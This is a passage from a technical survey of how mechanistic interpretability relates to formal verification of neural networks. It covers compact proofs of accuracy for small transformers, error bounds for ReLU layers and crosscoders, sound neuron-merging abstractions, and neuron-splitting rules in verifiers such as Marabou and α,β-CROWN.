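| Scope | A box of activations at one layer | 1,280 listed prompts |
| Error | A proved limit, often large | None, for the choice between two marks |
| Interventions covered | None | Removing each edge |
| Meaning | Automatic labels for features | A readable rule for one head, but not for the MLP |

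Bounding an imperfect explanation can be done for models people already use. Ladner and Althoff analysed replacements for models with up to 2.6 billion parameters, and their method requires no prior guess about what a layer does. However, the bounds are too loose to support the feature labels that someone interpreting the model would read. Somani's result is precise enough to count as a mechanistic claim, but each new behaviour requires its own task definition, program and list of prompts.

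The projects are compatible, because one project's bounds are loose partly due to components that the other removes. Ladner and Althoff found wider gaps between their proved bounds and the errors they could demonstrate for JumpReLU and TopK replacements than for GPT-2's ReLU ones. They recommend designing both models and replacements with verification in mind. A ReLU transcoder for one of Somani's MLPs would be a practical test. Both networks would be piecewise linear, so with enough time a verifier could split undecided neurons and features until the bound on the difference between the two networks was exact. The first MLP in the quotation-mark circuit would be a good place to start, since the existing proof relies on it but doesn't show what its neurons detect.

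## Can interpretability findings make verification easier?

A verifier normally starts with a network's weights and a property to prove, but no explanation of how the network works. An explanation might let it skip many of the cases it would otherwise have to check. The most direct evidence comes from work on compact proofs, in which researchers turn an explanation of a network into a proof about its accuracy and measure how much computation the explanation saves.

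### From an explanation to a proof

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers to pick the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63, with an average accuracy of 99.92%. Each model has one attention head and no ReLU neurons, so there are no activation patterns to search. The experiment can show whether understanding a model shortens proofs about it, but not whether that understanding reduces the number of patterns to check.

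The longest proof consists of running a model on all 16.8 million possible sequences and counting the right answers. To find a shorter proof, Gross and colleagues worked out how the models solve the task. The attention head gives each number about 3.4 times as much weight as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to into the output. The order of the numbers hardly matters.

The first shortcut relies on a convexity property of softmax. If the model is right on every sequence that contains only the original's largest number, its last number, and at most one other of its numbers, it is also right on the original. For (5, 9, 40, 12), the proof can check sequences such as (5, 5, 40, 12) and (9, 9, 40, 12) instead. It also assumes whichever order is worst for the model, which makes little difference because order barely matters.

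Even shorter proofs avoid going through every combination of three numbers by finding the worst case for each part of the model separately and adding the results. This ignores cancellation between parts, as interval arithmetic did for h4. Suppose one part contributes y and another contributes −y, give or take 0.1, where y runs from 0 to 10. The sum never falls below −0.1, but adding the two separate minimums gives −10.1. Gross and colleagues recover most of the lost precision by moving the second part's average for each y into the first part before taking the minimums, which restores the bound of −0.1 in the example. Their explanation of the model shows which parts vary with which numbers, and therefore where this step will help.

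| What the proof goes through | Arithmetic operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every sequence | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Combinations of three numbers | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Combinations of two numbers | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| Combinations of two, without moving the averages | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

The first shortcut reduces the computation by a factor of four million and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points, while the next reduces the computation by only another factor of 16 and lowers the guarantee by a further 25 points. Gross and colleagues tried 102 strategies, 100 of them variants of the shorter proof, and many gave guarantees near zero. Among proofs of the same length, guarantees tended to be higher for models that fitted the explanation more closely.

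### Why small errors add up

No explanation describes a trained model exactly, so a proof has to account for what the explanation leaves out. In these transformers, the table of attention scores for all pairs of numbers has one dominant component, which gives larger numbers more attention and is about 620 times as large as the next. Dropping the other components causes only a small error.

The table is a product of several matrices, and simplifying each matrix before multiplying would be quicker. But then the proof has to assume that the parts left out combine in the worst possible way. When Gross and colleagues tried this, the bound on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy guarantee worthless.

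The same thing happens with simple sums. A hundred independent errors of plus or minus 0.01 typically add up to about 0.1, but without information about their signs, a proof has to allow for a total of 1. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up in a network. If so, better interpretability would not remove the problem, and they suggest that researchers may have to settle for guarantees about typical cases.

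### Proofs about ReLU layers

Two follow-ups apply the method to networks with ReLUs. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) studies a one-layer transformer with 512 ReLUs that adds two numbers modulo 59. Earlier researchers had described the ReLU layer's inputs and outputs, but not how the layer turns one into the other.

Yip and colleagues found that each neuron's total follows a cosine wave, cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ), where k is one of four frequencies and φ is the neuron's own phase. The neuron's weight on a candidate answer c follows another wave, cos(kc + 2φ). Neurons that share a frequency have phases spread around the circle, so adding up their outputs approximates an integral:

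∫ ReLU[cos(k(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(k(a + b − c)),

with φ running from −π to π. Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve. The result is largest when c is the correct sum, and the layer's actual output also includes a factor that is the same for every neuron of that frequency.

This explanation removes the need to consider activation patterns, meaning which neurons are on for each pair of inputs. The error of a sum of rectangles depends on how wide they are and how steep the curve is. Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into a linear half, which is easy to handle exactly, and an absolute-value half, for which the curve's slope never exceeds 2. When a neuron switches, the curve gets a corner, but the slope limit holds on both sides. One pass over the neurons' phases therefore bounds the error for all 3,481 pairs.

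The resulting bounds limit the error to at most 48% to 70% of the integral's average size, depending on the frequency, while the actual error is 3% to 5%. They are too loose to prove that the network answers correctly. At frequency 12, for example, an answer that is wrong by 5 has a cosine of 0.994, only slightly below the right answer's 1. Yip and colleagues bound the layer's error but don't prove anything about accuracy.

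They trained 150 more models from different random seeds. In 100 of the 151 models, every neuron used the same main frequency for its input and output. Among those 100 models, where the integral closely matched what the model computes, the median bound was 40%, compared with 85% for a bound that doesn't use the explanation.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) proves accuracy for networks with one hidden layer of ReLUs. Given two of the 120 possible rearrangements of five objects, the network has to name the rearrangement that results from performing one after the other. Its neurons represent each rearrangement by how it permutes a small set of vectors, such as five evenly spaced points in four-dimensional space. In the ideal case, there is a neuron for every pair of these vectors, and the score of a candidate answer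 depends only on how it differs from the correct one. A network like this that is right for one pair of inputs is right for all 14,400.

Their verifier uses this symmetry in three steps:

1. It builds an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly, and runs it once to find the margin between the right answer and its closest rival.
2. For each pair of inputs, it bounds how much the real network's scores can differ from the ideal ones.
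3. It counts the pairs for which the margin is larger than that difference could overturn.

The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45 of 100 networks. It took 0.75 seconds on average, compared with 2.20 seconds for running every pair. This small saving would grow with the number of rearrangements, because the computation needed to run every pair rises with the cube of that number, while the computation needed for the proof rises with its square.

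### Guidance and proof

Wu and colleagues use an explanation to guide the proof, but they require their verifier to return a valid lower limit on accuracy whatever the explanation is. Otherwise someone could supply a false claim of perfect accuracy as the explanation and get it back as a theorem. With a wrong explanation, the idealised network usually differs so much from the real one that the lower limit drops to zero.

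The result therefore tests the explanation. The guarantee was near zero for about half the networks, and inspection showed that many of these departed from the proposed mechanism, some by lacking neurons for certain pairs of vectors. Among the 55 networks without the known faults, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

Proofs based on an older explanation of the same networks always gave a guarantee of 0%. Patching experiments had not exposed the gaps in that explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated those experiments on a model that it could not fit, the results still seemed to support it. A high guarantee is strong evidence for an explanation, but the researchers caution that a failed proof is only weak evidence against one. The older explanation includes correct observations, and their way of turning it into a proof may have been too pessimistic.

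In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) used criteria from the philosophy of science, such as simplicity and accuracy, to compare compact proofs with clustering, sparse autoencoders and circuit analysis. They judged compact proofs promising because the method accounts for many of these criteria. Jaburi also worked on the proofs for rearrangements.

Some proofs cover only an idealised network. *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) shows that ReLU networks constructed from cosine and square waves almost surely reach perfect accuracy at modular addition as their width grows without limit. To extend this result to a trained network, someone would still have to bound how far that network is from the idealised one, as in the second step above.

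### Can a program supply the explanation?

In all these cases, people had to work out a mechanism by hand and design a proof around it. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes a way to avoid this manual work in principle. A crosscoder is similar to a sparse autoencoder, but it uses one set of features to reconstruct a model's activations at many layers. A general method for turning a crosscoder into a proof would apply to any model that has a crosscoder.

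The recipe bounds the error one layer at a time. If a layer can stretch the difference between two activation vectors by at most a factor K, the error after it is at most K times the error before it, plus any new error the layer introduces. These factors multiply across layers, so with K = 3, an error bound of 0.01 grows to 7.29 over six layers even if no layer introduces new error. The bounds obtained so far are informative for a single MLP layer but not for a whole model.

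New errors arise because features interact inside neurons. If one feature contributes 2 to a neuron's total and another contributes −1, the neuron outputs 1, but applying the ReLU to each contribution separately and adding the results gives 2. To avoid checking every combination, the proof uses only the largest contribution at each neuron and counts the rest as error. In an ordinary crosscoder for a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the largest contribution made up only 30% of the total on average.

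Penalizing the smaller contributions during training raised this share to 60% with almost no loss in reconstruction. In one layer, a crosscoder trained with the penalty kept 63% of its performance when each neuron received only its largest contribution, compared with 10% for one trained without it. Stronger penalties made reconstruction much worse. As with the retrained autoencoders for GPT-2, part of the gain comes from choosing a replacement that is easier to analyse, so the gain doesn't show that the original model computes in this simpler way.

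### Merging neurons that behave alike

*DeepAbstract* (Ashok, Hashemi and colleagues, 2020) shrinks a network before verifying it by merging neurons that do nearly the same thing. The method runs sample inputs through the network and groups neurons in the same layer that give similar outputs. It keeps one neuron from each group and replaces that neuron's outgoing weights with the sum of the whole group's. A verifier then analyses the smaller network, and the method widens the resulting bounds so that they also hold for the original.

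In a digit classifier with six layers of 300 neurons, the verifier DeepPoly proved 197 of 200 images robust in 48 minutes. After merging removed 14.7% of the neurons, the whole process took 36 minutes and gave proofs for 195 images. With 19.4% removed, DeepPoly still proved 196 images robust for the smaller network, but none of those proofs carried over to the original network because the widened bounds were too loose.

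The widening may also be too small, because it depends on how much the merged neurons differ on the sampled inputs, while a robustness proof also has to cover the inputs in between. One example is the altered three-neuron network from the section on counting, with output h1 − h2 − h3. On the small box it outputs 2·x2, which ranges from −1 to 1. If x2 is 0 in every sample, h1 and h2 agree on all the samples, and merging them leaves one neuron with an outgoing weight of 1 − 1 = 0. The smaller network then outputs 0 everywhere in the box. Since the measured difference between h1 and h2 is also 0, the method doesn't widen the bounds, and it would wrongly conclude that the original network always outputs 0 there. Real samples are more varied, but they can't rule out such errors.

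Chau, Křetínský and Mohr (2023), in *Syntactic vs Semantic Linear Abstraction and Refinement of Neural Networks*, go further and replace a neuron with a weighted combination of several others. In networks with 400 or more neurons, they could remove 80% of the neurons without a significant loss of accuracy, compared with 55% for a method that uses neurons' incoming weights instead of their behaviour. Their error bound also applies only to the sampled inputs, and they did not run a verifier on the smaller networks, so the 80% figure shows how far the networks can be compressed, not whether they become easier to verify.

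Other methods use proved bounds to decide which neurons to merge. In *Fully Automatic Neural Network Reduction for Formal Verification* (2023), the verifier looks for neurons with similar values across the input region, such as those for neighbouring pixels, and builds a smaller network whose possible outputs include all of the original's. On the small box, h1 and h2 both range from 0.5 to 2.5. Replacing each with that whole range gives the altered network an output range of −2 to 2, which contains the true range but is twice as wide.

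*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) calls such a simplification a sound abstraction, meaning that any property proved for the simplified network also holds for the original. The reverse isn't guaranteed, so a counterexample in the simplified network may be a false alarm. If it is, the verifier restores some detail until that counterexample disappears, and tries again. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) describes how the tool CORA merges neurons this way, layer by layer. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) applies the idea to explanations. If fixing certain pixels provably guarantees the predicted class in the merged network, it also guarantees that class in the original.

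With sound merging, a poor choice of neurons gives loose bounds and wastes time, but can't produce a false proof. None of these methods requires knowing what the merged neurons detect.

An interpretability finding is riskier when it becomes part of the property to prove, as when someone treats a mined pattern as the definition of a digit. Suppose a verifier proves that the network answers *car* whenever the "wheel neuron" is on, but the neuron actually responds to any round shape. The theorem is still true of the neuron, but readers may wrongly take it as a claim about wheels, and no verifier can detect the mislabelling. The label needs separate evidence, such as tests on pictures of plates and clocks.

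### Choosing which neuron to split

Branch and bound offers a safer use for uncertain findings. Whichever unstable neuron the verifier splits on, the two cases together cover every input, so a bad choice can only slow the search. The slowdown can be large, especially when the choice comes early, because every later case inherits that choice. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (Davis, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the main rules for choosing a neuron.

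| Rule | How it chooses a neuron |
|---|---|
| BaBSR | Uses the current bounds to estimate how much each split would help |
| FSB | Makes a shortlist with BaBSR, then tries one split on each candidate |
| Pseudo-impact | Estimates how much each split would affect the solver's remaining violations of the ReLU conditions |
| Learned policy | Uses a neural network trained on earlier verification problems |
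| Lookahead | Tries two splits in a row for each candidate on a shortlist |

Lu and Kumar introduced learned policies in 2019. These policies need training in advance, and Davis and colleagues note that they usually depend on the kind of problem they were trained on.

In the verifier Marabou, lookahead scores a trial split by how many other neurons become stable. If *a* neurons become stable in one case and *b* in the other, the score is *ab*/(*a* + *b* + 1). A split that stabilises five neurons in each case scores 2.3, while one that stabilises nine in one case and one in the other scores 0.8. Balanced splits score higher because the verifier has to finish both cases.

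The trials can also show that a neuron is off in every case, as h5 was after the splits on h1 and h2. That neuron is then off throughout the region, so the verifier can record this and never split on it.

Davis and colleagues used lookahead only for the first few levels of the search, then returned to a faster rule. The largest gain came on 235 problems about activation patterns, where Marabou with BaBSR solved 47 instead of 30, an increase of 57%. Changing the depth setting from 5 to 4 or 6 reduced the number solved to 36, and 188 remained unsolved even in the best case. On digit classifiers, the change ranged from three fewer problems solved to eleven more.

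In α,β-CROWN, which already used FSB, lookahead solved only two more problems out of 1,072, but it was an average of 15% to 24% faster on the proofs that needed splitting. The trials save time mainly on hard problems. One easy problem in Marabou took 2.5 seconds instead of 0.2, while a hard one took 66 seconds instead of 538.

### Would circuits help?

None of the rules in the table uses information about what a neuron detects or which circuit it belongs to. An experiment could test whether that information helps. For each property, researchers would find a circuit for the relevant behaviour and have the verifier split on the circuit's unstable neurons first. They would run the same verifier on the same problems with BaBSR, FSB and lookahead, and compare the number of cases and the total time, including the time spent finding the circuit.

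Circuits used to guide splitting wouldn't need certificates, because an unreliable circuit could still save time and couldn't make the proof wrong. Hadad and colleagues found circuits far faster by sampling than by certifying them, though most of the sampled ones for digits were not robust. Researchers could also spread the work of finding a circuit by reusing it for many images of the same class.

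Neurons in a circuit tend to have a strong effect on the output, which bound-based scores already estimate. The comparison should therefore include, as a control, neurons outside the circuit with equally high BaBSR scores. If those work just as well, knowing the circuit adds nothing. A milder version would use the circuit only to shortlist neurons for lookahead, a role that Davis and colleagues suggest for learned policies.

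The results may be modest because the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, which make up a circuit, are not necessarily the parts whose state is uncertain, which the verifier needs to split on. In the original three-neuron network, let x1 run from 1 to 5 and x2 from −0.5 to 0.5. A circuit found from samples near (1.5, 0) would consist of h1 and h2, which produce the whole output there. Both are always on throughout the input region, so the verifier has no need to split on them. The only unstable neuron is h3, which the circuit leaves out.
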